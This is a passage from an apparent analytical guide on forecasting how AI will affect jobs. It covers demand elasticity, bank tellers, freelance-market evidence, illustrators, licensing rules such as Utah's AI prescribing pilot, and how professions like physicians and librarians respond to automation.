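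Legal mandates usually make demand inelastic. A company that must have one audit a year will not order a second if audits become cheaper.

Richmond also lists public budgets among the things that hold demand down, but their effect depends on whether spending or the amount of work is fixed. Suppose a city budgets $1 million a year for translating public information. If the cost per page halves and the city still spends it all, it gets twice as many pages. The elasticity is 1, and no translator loses work. If the law requires only certain forms in three languages, the city may order the same number of pages and spend the other $500,000 on roads. The elasticity is then zero, and translators lose half their work.

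Insured patients do not pay the full price of their care. If an insurer pays a clinic a set fee for each scan, and AI makes reading scans cheaper, the clinic keeps the savings and the patient's bill does not change. Demand may grow later if the insurer lowers the fee and agrees to cover more scans.

Demand is also inelastic when the work is a small share of a product's cost. Suppose technical writing makes up 5 per cent of the cost of a machine, and demand for the machine has an elasticity of 2. Halving the cost of the writing makes the machine 2.5 per cent cheaper and raises sales by about 5 per cent. If each machine needs the same manual as before, the elasticity of demand for technical writing is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. It would be higher if the manufacturer used the savings to write better manuals or publish them in more languages.

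The extra machine sales also create work for engineers and salespeople, so the occupation that AI speeds up may get little of the benefit. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found a similar pattern in American census and patent records covering more than a century. Occupations whose tasks overlapped more with new technology tended to lose employment, but when an industry received more relevant patents, employment tended to grow in all its occupations.

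### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines took over two of their most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks seeking a larger market share opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial products and helping customers with unusual problems.

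By these figures, urban branches employed about 7 per cent fewer tellers in 2004, since 13/20 × 1.43 is 0.93. The new branches therefore replaced most but not all of the lost jobs, although Bessen reports that the total number of tellers did not fall. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper and partly because, as *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out, many states relaxed their limits on opening them in the 1980s and 1990s. Without that change, tellers might have fared much worse.

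The number of American bank branches peaked in 2010, according to LSU's *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches* (2025), and *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) found that it fell by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, there were 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, and the bureau expects that number to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035.

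Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit them. Business Insider's *Bye bye, bank tellers* reports that a deposit at JPMorgan Chase cost 65 cents with a teller, 8 cents at a cash machine and 3 cents on a phone. Tellers' share of deposits fell from 90 per cent in 2007 to 42 per cent in 2014.

An assessor in 2004 could have measured the demand for branches accurately and still made a bad forecast, because customers wanted banking rather than branches. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Demand for financial accounts may grow when bookkeepers become more productive, but that will not help them if business owners can get their accounts directly from software.

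### When automating a task pays

Prices fall only if someone finds AI worth using. Esposito and Zhang's test is whether computing, plus a person's time spent on review and correction, costs less than having a person do the task. The comparison must be between results of acceptable quality, so it includes the cost of failed attempts.

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour at a wage of $40 an hour. An AI system can do it with $6 of computing, including failed attempts, but a worker on the same wage must spend 15 minutes checking and correcting the result. The total is $16, so automation saves $24. If checking takes 55 minutes, the total is almost $43, which is more than the task cost originally. Even if computing were free, automation would then save only about $3.

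Higher wages make automation more attractive. If the output takes 15 minutes to check, AI is worth using at a wage of $40 an hour when the computing costs less than $30. At $20 an hour, the computing must cost less than $15. Imas and Shukla say there is plenty of evidence that companies automate more when labour costs rise, though they give no figures.

*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an executive at the chip maker Nvidia who said his team spends more on AI than on the people who use it. It also reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. These are unusually heavy users, and a large bill does not show that AI makes each result more expensive. A programmer who costs twice as much with AI but finishes three times as much usable work costs less per result.

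Computing costs seem to matter less in ordinary business use. Anthropic (2025) found that companies paying by the amount of text processed used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks but dominated usage. Anthropic concludes that cost is immaterial, which is slightly too strong, because companies may use AI most where it saves the most expensive labour and might still use it more if it were cheaper.

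Setting up an AI system also costs money, which favours large companies. If a system costs $200,000 and saves $5,000 per worker a year, a company with 10 workers needs four years to recover the cost, while one with 1,000 workers needs about two weeks. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how much scale matters for 420 tasks that involve interpreting images. They surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate the work had to be, then combined the answers with estimates of what it costs to train AI to that standard.

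If each company developed its own system, automation would be worth the cost for only about 11 per cent of the wages spent on these tasks. Most of the savings would come from partly automating tasks, because the last few percentage points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive. The 11 per cent share would rise sharply if one system served every company that does the task. The higher share is more relevant to office work, where small companies can rent the same general-purpose AI as large ones, so the 11 per cent should not be read as a limit on what AI will do there.

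### Pressure from competitors

Market pressure is the push to use AI that comes from rivals' prices and buyers' budgets. Suppose two bookkeeping firms each charge $100 for a month's accounts that cost them $90 to prepare. One uses AI to cut its cost to $60 and lowers its price to $80. The other must adopt AI, match the new price at a loss of $10 per client, or lose its clients. Its staff may be convinced that their own methods are better, but that will help only if clients agree and pay extra.

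A monopoly would also gain $30 from each set of accounts, so it has a reason to adopt AI, but it can wait because it has no competitors. A public body has no rivals to undercut it either, and a department that saves money may get a smaller budget next time. People paid by the hour can earn less by working faster. A freelancer who charges $60 an hour for a ten-hour job earns $600, but only $360 if AI shortens the job to six hours. To earn the same from that job, the freelancer would have to charge $100 an hour or agree on a fixed price of $600.

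Weak competition protects jobs by delaying AI adoption, but it can make the eventual losses worse. Once a monopoly adopts AI, it may keep the savings instead of lowering its price, and then even very elastic demand cannot create jobs. Strong competition brings AI adoption sooner and lowers prices, which is good for employment if the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

There is little direct evidence that competition speeds up the adoption of AI, but bank branches offer a comparison. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan studied branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 in *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025). Banks tended to keep branches where depositors took little notice of interest rates, because they could pay those depositors less. They closed more branches where customers compared rates. Market pressure would produce this pattern, but customers who compared rates were also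 more likely to bank online, so some of the closures may reflect less use of branches.

### Estimating the elasticity for an occupation

The best evidence is a past price change that wasn't caused by demand, such as one that followed new software or a change in regulated fees. Suppose new software made bookkeeping 20 per cent cheaper in one town, and the amount sold rose by 12 per cent. The elasticity would be the logarithm of 1.12 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.8, or 0.51. But if the number of businesses in the town also grew by 5 per cent, the lower price caused only part of the increase, and the estimate falls to 0.29. With an *A* of 1.5, this correction raises the predicted job loss from 18 to 25 per cent.

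Without such a price change to study, an assessor can divide the work by type of buyer. Suppose 60 per cent of an occupation's hours are spent on work the law requires, with an elasticity of 0.1, and 40 per cent on optional advice, with an elasticity of 1.5. If *A* is 1.5 for both, every 100 hours become about 42 hours of required work and 49 of advice, a loss of 9 per cent. The calculation also shows that the members of the occupation in danger are those who mainly do the required work.

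Interviews can help if buyers are asked how much more they would buy in total at a lower price. A firm that cuts its price by a tenth may gain many customers, most of them from its competitors, but it would lose those gains if every firm made the same cut. It is also better to compare buyers' answers with what they did after earlier price changes.

The assessor also has to choose *A*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. These gains apply to particular tasks. If AI makes a worker 30 per cent more productive at tasks that fill half the week, *A* for the whole job is only about 1.13. The AI agents of late 2026 can do more than the tools in most of those studies, so it makes sense to try higher values too.

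| Productivity multiple | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 1.2 | *e* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1.15 | −8% | −3% | +3% | +9% |
| *A* = 1.5 | −22% | −8% | +8% | +28% |
| *A* = 3 | −48% | −20% | +25% | +93% |

A mistake about elasticity changes the forecast by a few percentage points when productivity gains are small, but when they are large it can turn a forecast of a boom into one of a collapse. The last row is also the least reliable, particularly on the right, because demand would probably start to run out before the price had fallen by two-thirds.

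Existing estimates are not precise enough to remove this uncertainty. For teachers, Richmond's language model gave elasticities of 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin schools that Richmond cites found 0.72, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. If *A* were 1.5, employment would fall by 25 per cent at the lowest figure and 11 per cent at the highest. An assessor could therefore be fairly confident that employment would decline. If an occupation's plausible range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, however, employment could rise or fall.

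## Asking who buys the work and whether they can take it from AI

A buyer is whoever pays for the work: an employer, a business client, a consumer or a public body. Suppose AI cuts the price of a simple illustration from $200 to $2, and people start using fifty times as many pictures. Illustrators could still lose most of their work, because a café owner can now make a menu picture without them. Someone who wants a drawing by an artist they have followed for years probably won't accept a machine's version, even if it looks much the same. The two drawings may take the same skill and time, but they have different buyers.

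An assessor can ask five questions about each kind of buyer.

| Question | Answer that raises the threat | Answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer need the work for a business, or enjoy it for itself? | It is an input, like a picture for a company blog | They enjoy it for itself, like a concert |
| Can the buyer judge its quality? | Yes, so trying AI is safe | No, and they know it, so they pay someone they trust |
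| What does an error cost, and who pays for it? | Little, or somebody else pays | A lot, and the buyer pays |
| Does the buyer want to know that a person made it? | No | Yes, and they can check |
| Does the buyer pay job by job or employ someone? | Job by job | Through employment |

As with elasticity, it helps to divide the work by type of buyer first. An illustrator who earns most of their income from company blogs is in more danger than one who earns it from fans, even though both have the same job title.

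### Spotting a mistake and paying for it

A baker can see whether a picture of a cake looks right, so she risks little by trying AI first and hiring an illustrator only if the result is poor. A tenant who gets AI to write a letter to the landlord may not notice that it cites the wrong law. People who know they can't judge a piece of work often pay a professional they trust, but buyers' ignorance protects an occupation only if they are aware of it. A company that translates its instructions into a language none of its staff can read, for example, may be happy with a bad translation.

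The choice also depends on how much a mistake would cost the buyer. Suppose a freelancer charges $300 for a job and makes a serious mistake in 1% of jobs, while AI costs $20, including the buyer's time, and makes one in 5% of jobs. If a mistake costs the buyer $2,000, the expected cost is 300 + 0.01 × 2,000 = $320 with the freelancer and 20 + 0.05 × 2,000 = $120 with AI. The two are equal when a mistake costs $7,000, and above that the freelancer is the better choice. If the freelancer has insurance that covers the buyer's losses, the break-even point falls to $5,600, because the buyer no longer bears the cost of the freelancer's mistakes.

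This reasoning fails when the mistake harms someone other than the buyer. If faulty instructions injure a customer who never receives compensation, the manufacturer has no financial reason to hire a better technical writer, however bad the injury. Before concluding that AI won't take over work because errors in it are dangerous, the assessor therefore has to check that the buyer would have to pay for those errors, or at least cares about the people they would harm.

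### Orders that never arrive

An employer who wants AI to do an employee's work has to reorganise the job and then reassign or dismiss the employee, but a client who uses freelancers can simply not place the next order. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the economist Xiang Hui says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers use AI in their own work, but their clients can use the same tools instead of hiring them.

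Freelance platforms therefore offer an early view of what happens when buyers are free to switch to AI. Demirci and colleagues examined 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023, The Decoder reports. After ChatGPT appeared, listings for work that is easy to automate fell 21 per cent relative to more manual work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises this and other research. Listings for image creation fell 17 per cent after image generators arrived, and in fields such as writing and translation, short jobs declined the most. In work that AI mostly assists, such as machine learning, skilled freelancers got more jobs while beginners got fewer.

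The most detailed independent study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed kinds of work, such as translation, relative to unexposed kinds, such as audio production. The gap was 9.6 per cent in the last four quarters, so the effect was still growing after three years.

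These falls are smaller than the 21 per cent drop in listings, probably in part because the two studies counted different things. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who already had work on Upwork in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. They therefore left out newcomers who never found a first client and freelancers who gave up and closed their accounts.

Siddiq and Zhang also tried to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get, using their hourly rate and three kinds of profile information (their self-description, their education and past jobs, and their reviews on the platform). In the most exposed work, the combined importance of the profile information fell by 7.8 per cent after ChatGPT, while the importance of price rose by 1.1 per cent. Part of that fall is built into the method, because the contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts,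 which was also falling. This makes the rise for price more striking. Clients also shifted their orders towards cheaper freelancers.

Clients now give less weight to how freelancers describe themselves, and also to their degrees and previous jobs. The first change could be because AI can write an impressive profile for anyone, but degrees and previous jobs are harder to fake. Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work and so see less reason to pay for experience. If they are right, a good reputation is becoming less protection in the occupations where people most need it.

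Raw counts of recent postings look worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance platforms, cites the data company Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (32 per cent), IT and networking (27 per cent) and translation (20 per cent). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by another 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. The counts don't separate AI from other reasons for posting less work, such as clients moving to a rival platform.

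The size of the jobs that disappeared does suggest that AI played a part. Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. These include translating an ordinary document or designing an event poster, which many clients can now do quickly themselves with AI.

### The study by OpenAI and Upwork

In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Upwork published a more hopeful account. Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT and does not want to be known for destroying livelihoods, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. They are also partners. In *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*, Yeung (2026) describes Upwork's app inside ChatGPT and notes that the two companies had announced joint AI training for freelancers the previous December.

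Chin and colleagues compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Some activities that are gaining share on Upwork are common in ChatGPT and others are not. If clients were simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, the activities most common in ChatGPT should be losing share on Upwork. Chin and colleagues consider the mixed pattern consistent with businesses still hiring freelancers to implement, produce and deliver things. That is plausible, since a client might plan an advertising campaign with ChatGPT and then pay somebody to make it.

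But a category's share of jobs can grow while the number of jobs in it falls. Suppose clients post 1,000 jobs in one year, 200 of them for design, and 700 the next year, 161 of them for design. Design's share has risen from 20 to 23 per cent, although the number of design jobs has fallen by almost a fifth. A study of shares can show which kinds of freelance work are faring best, but not whether freelancers as a whole are losing orders to AI.

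AI-related projects have larger budgets, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that they also involve more hours, so they do not necessarily pay a better hourly rate. They can also be getting smaller while remaining larger than other projects. Huxiu gives Upwork figures showing that in the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90 per cent higher than a year earlier, but average revenue per contract was 13 per cent lower. Clients' total spending on these contracts was therefore about 65 per cent higher (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65).

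Upwork's own account had been less optimistic in 2025, when its data suggested that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). This fits the independent evidence better than the claim that AI only makes projects bigger. The $5,000 jobs often go to different people from those who lose the $100 jobs.

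These figures don't apply directly to employees. A game studio's staff illustrator also knows the characters, attends planning meetings and can fix a picture an hour before a deadline. The studio would have to replace all of that, while a client who orders single pictures needs to replace only the picture.

### Illustrators, companies and fans

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include illustrators, surveyed about 800 people in its professions. Of the illustrators, 26 per cent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37 per cent said the value of their income had fallen. The figures are a poor estimate for all illustrators, because people who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. But they show that lost commissions were common long before image generators reached their present quality.

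Commercial illustration is especially vulnerable because the typical business client doesn't want a picture for its own sake. The client wants a blog post that doesn't look empty or a slide that holds people's attention. A picture that is good enough for that is good enough, and the client can see whether it is. Skill doesn't help much when the client never needed it. In research that *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises, image generators reduced artists' jobs and earnings on Upwork, and even highly rated freelancers suffered. (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* adds that the results for this group were not always statistically significant.)

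Some clients come back to have AI-generated pictures repaired. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, puts the number of jobs repairing AI output on the marketplace Freelancer.com, including text, code and video, at 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026, 87 per cent more than a year earlier. Graphics were in greatest demand.

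These jobs are often badly paid. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down an offer of about $500 to correct 13 to 15 AI pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes. At Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour, $500 covers about half an hour per picture. Another freelancer reported that a single picture for a tarot deck could take two or three hours. At that speed, correcting the children's book pictures at Van Linda's rate would cost between $1,800 and $2,700.

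Clients who learn this may hire an illustrator from the start next time. But repair work depends on faults such as extra fingers, which image generators produce less and less often, so it would be unwise to plan a career around repairs.

Other businesses care who made a picture because their own customers do. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, released an advertising image and insisted that people had made it. Fans pointed out suspicious details, and the company admitted that parts of the image came from AI. A bank that used the same software for a leaflet about savings accounts would probably get no complaints. An assessor therefore has to consider the client's customers as well as the client.

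Collectors and fans are less likely than other buyers to replace an artist with AI. A collector who pays for an original drawing wants that object and its history, and a fan may want to support the artist or own something the artist touched. But someone who wants a portrait of their role-playing game character may care only that it has the right armour.

Most illustrators also cannot replace companies with fans. To earn $40,000 a year from companies that pay $500 per commission, an illustrator needs 80 commissions. If fans pay $50 each, the same income takes 800, or more than three every working day. A few artists have enough admirers to charge much more. The others would have to become famous before they could follow the advice to find buyers who value human work.

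### Do people pay more for human work?

Experiments usually find that people prefer work they believe a human made. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants. People valued pictures less when they were labelled as AI-made, even if they considered the pictures indistinguishable from human work.

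But people can give a picture a lower rating without giving up any money or time. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) tested whether people would act on such a preference. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and paid more than 650 people $3.50 each to read and assess it. Half the participants knew AI had written it, and the other half believed Brown had. After the first half, participants could read the ending by giving up some of their payment or spending time copying out text.

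Those who knew about the AI called the story less authentic and more predictable, but they were willing to give up as much money and time for the ending as the others were. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent of participants said they would pay less for a story by AI than for the same story by a person. This is good evidence that people overstate how much they will act on such preferences, at least for small purchases. The preference might matter more when someone is choosing a novel as a present than when they are paying a few cents to find out how a story ends.

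The preference may be stronger for emotional support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their accounts of emotional experiences. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive if they believed a person had written them. They also tended to choose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. This makes sense, because part of the value of sympathy is that somebody took the trouble to give it.

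Customers who prefer human work may still choose AI if it is cheap enough. Suppose a customer would pay up to $5 extra for a greetings card drawn by a person. If the human card costs $6 and the AI card $3, the customer buys the human one. If the AI card drops to 50 cents, the difference is $5.50 and the customer switches, even though their preference hasn't changed. A customer who would pay $6 extra would never switch, because even a free AI card would save them only $6. For work that AI can do at almost no cost, an assessor therefore needs to know whether buyers value the human contribution at the full price of the work, not just whether they would pay a little more for it.

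Buyers also need to be able to tell whether a person made the work. If sellers can pass off AI work as human, buyers will start to doubt honest sellers too. Suppose a buyer would pay $50 extra for human work but suspects that 40 per cent of the pictures sold as human work come from AI. Buying a picture sold as human work is then worth only $30 extra on average. Similarly, in Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped a person write a reply found it less supportive. Illustrators can reduce the doubt by showing sketches or drawing in front of customers, but this takes time that sellers of AI work don't need to spend.

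### AI music on Deezer

Fully AI-generated music gets few plays on the streaming service Deezer, which at first seems like strong evidence that people avoid AI work when they have a choice. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. They make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of streams of these tracks were fraudulent, meaning that someone had arranged the plays to collect royalties. If the fraudulent share were still 85 per cent, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

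Those numbers overstate the dislike of AI music. Uploads are new tracks, whereas most people listen to older songs or to artists they already know. Most new human tracks get very few listeners too. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners who wouldn't mind them are unlikely to come across them. A fair test would compare new AI tracks with new tracks by unknown musicians, giving both the same chance of being recommended.

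Listeners have trouble telling AI music from human music when nobody labels it. In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, 97 per cent of 9,000 people failed to identify which of three tracks came entirely from AI. Deezer's figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when a platform sides with human musicians than of what listeners would choose unaided. A platform that can save on royalties by recommending AI tracks has a reason to favour them instead.

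Like illustrators, musicians have different kinds of buyers. A fan who has followed a band for years may care a great deal about who is singing, but a company that needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar for a training video probably won't care who plays it. Deezer's streams don't include sales to such companies.

### When the law requires a person

Sometimes the buyer isn't free to choose AI. Richmond distinguishes regulatory reasons for keeping a person from relational and physical ones. The regulatory reasons differ in how much work they protect:

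- A licence reserves a service for qualified people, so nobody else may sell it.
- A required signature lets anyone, or any software, prepare the work as long as a qualified person approves it.
- Liability doesn't forbid anything, but makes somebody pay if the work causes harm.

Court reporters must still certify each transcript in most American jurisdictions, but a requirement that they be in the courtroom can protect more of their jobs. Suppose that for every hour in court, a reporter spends two more hours preparing the transcript, and AI cuts those two hours to 30 minutes of checking. The work then takes an hour and a half instead of three hours, so half as many reporters can certify the same number of transcripts. If the court also allows a recording device to replace the reporter in the courtroom, only the 30 minutes of checking remain, and a sixth of the original number of reporters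 are enough, even though a person still certifies every transcript.

Lawyers have wider protection, since the law bars AI from many parts of their job. They are also responsible for the documents they sign and file, and can't blame software for the errors. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. This responsibility gives lawyers a reason to check AI's work and clients a reason to pay them for doing so.

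However, rules about who may sell legal services don't stop people from doing the work themselves. Tenants can write their own letters and represent themselves in many courts, and they can ask a chatbot for help. A company can have its own staff draft a routine contract with AI and call a lawyer only when there is a dispute. An assessor should therefore find out how much of a profession's income comes from work that only its members may do, and how much from work that clients used to find too difficult to do themselves.

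### Utah's prescribing pilots

Governments can also loosen legal requirements step by step. Prescribing medicine is tightly controlled, but Utah has begun to let AI do some of it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that started on 5 October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

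Human review loosens in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, the AI saves the physician little more than the consultation. In the last, human work no longer grows in proportion to the number of patients. If the service had 1,000 patients a week and the physician checked 50 prescriptions, that would be one in 20. With 10,000 patients and the same sample, it would be one in 200. Asking only whether the law requires a human would get the answer "yes" at every stage, because a physician is still involved.

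The state has started with low-risk treatments. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects. The rule is a less permanent barrier than it looks, because regulators can use the error records from each stage to extend the permission to other medicines one at a time. Success with creams would not, however, show that AI can safely prescribe drugs like isotretinoin. The effect on doctors' employment may still be small for a long time, because many have more patients than they can see and would be glad to lose the acne cases.

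### Whom does a licence protect?

Licensing is well justified when buyers can't judge quality and mistakes are serious. A patient usually can't tell a correct prescription from a dangerous one, and compensation can't fully make up for damaged kidneys. A licence keeps out people who lack the training, and it lets the patient complain about someone who could lose their career. An AI system has no licence to lose and no money of its own to pay damages, so if a company sells the service, the law has to hold the company responsible.

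The less flattering view is that licences keep competitors out so that members can charge more. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a large American website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. Prices and reviews influenced customers' choices much more than licences did. Stricter licensing went with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that all licences protect the public, though customers are unlikely to mention faults such as bad wiring in a review until the faults cause harm.

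California's restrictions on the electronic recording of court hearings protect both the jobs of court reporters and the accuracy of the record. But Los Angeles has too few reporters, and people who couldn't afford to hire one privately were leaving important hearings without any transcript. In September 2024 the county's Superior Court decided to let judges record some of those hearings despite the restrictions. For people who would otherwise have no transcript, even an imperfect one made by AI would be better.

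An assessor can make a forecast without deciding which view is right, but the answer affects how long a rule is likely to last. Supporters can defend a rule more easily if they can point to harm it prevents, and less easily when there is a long queue for the service, because the people waiting have a reason to want the rule changed.

A licence can also save an occupation without saving all of its jobs, as in Richmond's example of lawyers who each handle more work. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each serve 50 clients a year. With AI each can serve 80, and lower fees increase the number of clients from 50,000 to 60,000. Only 750 lawyers are then needed, so a quarter lose their work even though every client still has a licensed lawyer. A limit on how much work one person may supervise would prevent this. Many American states already limit how many technicians each pharmacist may oversee. If a state capped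 the number of AI-written prescriptions that one physician could take responsibility for, demand for physicians would again grow with the number of patients.

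## Predicting how the members of an occupation will respond

How members of an occupation respond to AI can change how much it threatens them, so an assessor needs a way to predict their responses. Physicians could campaign to limit how many AI prescriptions each of them may supervise, or they could welcome the AI and hand over their acne cases. An illustrator whose clients have discovered image generators might start using one too, perhaps without telling other illustrators, or might join a lawsuit or retrain as a nurse.

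Income helps predict how members of an occupation will respond to AI, since people usually resist losing money. But it doesn't easily explain why some mathematicians with permanent jobs refuse to use AI, while many programmers without that security use it all day.

### Identity, norms and rival professions

Professional identity is what members of an occupation believe makes them members and gives their work its worth. Nelson and Irwin (2014), who studied librarians, describe it as the overlap between "who we are" and "what we do". A professional norm is a rule about proper work that members enforce on one another. A novelist who refuses to let AI write a chapter because they would feel like a fraud is protecting an identity. If they refuse because other novelists would stop recommending their books, they are following a norm. People can follow a norm publicly even if they care little about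 it themselves.

Occupations also compete for control over kinds of work, which the sociologist Andrew Abbott called jurisdictions in *The System of Professions* (1988). A profession claims a problem by persuading others that its knowledge is the right basis for diagnosing and treating it. For example, American clergy advised people with personal troubles until psychiatrists redefined many of those troubles as illnesses. Professions press their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. They often have to settle for partial control, such as supervising another occupation or dividing the work with it.

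AI can change which other occupations can credibly claim a profession's work. A nurse with a good diagnostic system may be able to handle cases that used to go to a doctor, so doctors might welcome using the system themselves but oppose nurses using it. Abbott's account also suggests why a profession may willingly give up hours of routine work but fight over one small task. If diagnosis is the reason doctors control treatment, losing it threatens their claim to the rest of their work, even if diagnosis takes only a tenth of their time.

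### Four questions about the members

An assessor can predict the likely response by asking:

1. Which tasks do members see as the heart of their work? Their own answers are a start. It also helps to look at what they give prizes for, what they make beginners practise and what they complain about having to do.
2. Does AI take those tasks or others?
3. Do colleagues or clients judge the work? Colleagues often care how somebody produced it, and they can withhold respect, references and jobs. Clients mostly see the result.
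4. What can members do together? A union that can stop production has a lot of power, and so does a profession that controls licences or training. Thousands of freelancers with thousands of separate clients have very little.

For the first two questions, the assessor can ask members to divide 100 points among their tasks according to how much each one makes them a member of the occupation. Take an imaginary illustrator and an imaginary programmer:

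| Task | Share of time | Points | Does AI take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator: drawing | 50% | 70 | Yes |
| Illustrator: developing ideas with clients | 20% | 25 | No |
| Illustrator: preparing files and invoices | 30% | 5 | Yes |
| Programmer: writing code | 50% | 20 | Yes |
| Programmer: deciding how the system should work | 20% | 60 | No |
| Programmer: testing and documentation | 30% | 20 | Yes |

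AI takes over tasks that fill 80 per cent of the time in both jobs, but those tasks account for 75 of the illustrator's points and only 40 of the programmer's. We would therefore expect the illustrator to be much angrier. The programmer could become angrier, though, as AI gets better at deciding how systems should work.

The answers to all four questions point towards different responses:

| Response | Conditions that favour it |
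|---|---|
| Open use | AI takes tasks that members are glad to lose |
| Hidden use | AI saves time on a central task, colleagues disapprove and clients can't tell |
| Redefining the job | AI takes a central task, but members can claim related work that somebody will pay for |
| Refusal | AI takes a central task, colleagues judge the work and members can afford to produce less |
| Organised resistance | AI takes a central task, and members can together withhold something that buyers need |
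| Leaving | AI takes a central task, buyers don't mind, and members have little power but other options |

These are tendencies rather than laws, and most occupations show several of the responses at once.

### Doctors who want to protect different things

Members of a profession may disagree about what is central to their work. *Same Threat, Different Futures* (2026), a study presented to the American Sociological Association, used 72 in-depth interviews with physicians to find out which tasks they hoped to keep. Some most wanted to protect specialised analysis, such as diagnosis, while others most wanted to protect patient care. They also disagreed about whether to do the work themselves or oversee AI doing it.

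| | Wants to do the work personally | Wants to oversee AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protects analysis | Analyses cases with AI's help | Lets AI analyse cases and checks the results |
| Protects care | Hands analysis to AI and spends the time with patients | Supervises AI's analysis so that care reaches more people |

Women leaned towards doing the work personally and men towards oversight. Doctors trained in the United States put more weight on controlling the analysis, while those trained abroad put more on providing care. These differences are worth following up, but with 72 people spread over four groups, they are too uncertain to use as estimates. The study also records doctors' hopes, which may differ from what they do when a hospital installs a particular system.

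Asking only a profession's leaders how its members will respond can mislead. For example, if oversight of AI becomes the prestigious part of medicine, the doctors who already have more status may gain most, and they may also negotiate the rules.

In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), based on 1,342 responses, 72 per cent of physicians reported using AI in their practice, up from 48 per cent in 2024. The average number of uses rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. A doctor can be pleased to have AI write up a consultation and still object to having it make the diagnosis, so a single question about whether doctors "accept AI" would not show which uses they welcome and which they oppose.

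### Librarians and search engines

Internet search threatened something that librarians considered central to their profession, which was finding the best answer to a person's question. Nelson and Irwin analysed 199 articles about the internet that appeared over 22 years in journals for American librarians. The University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013) describes four stages:

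1. Librarians dismissed search engines as a niche technology that wouldn't spread.
2. They accepted search engines for simple questions but considered themselves better at interpreting information.
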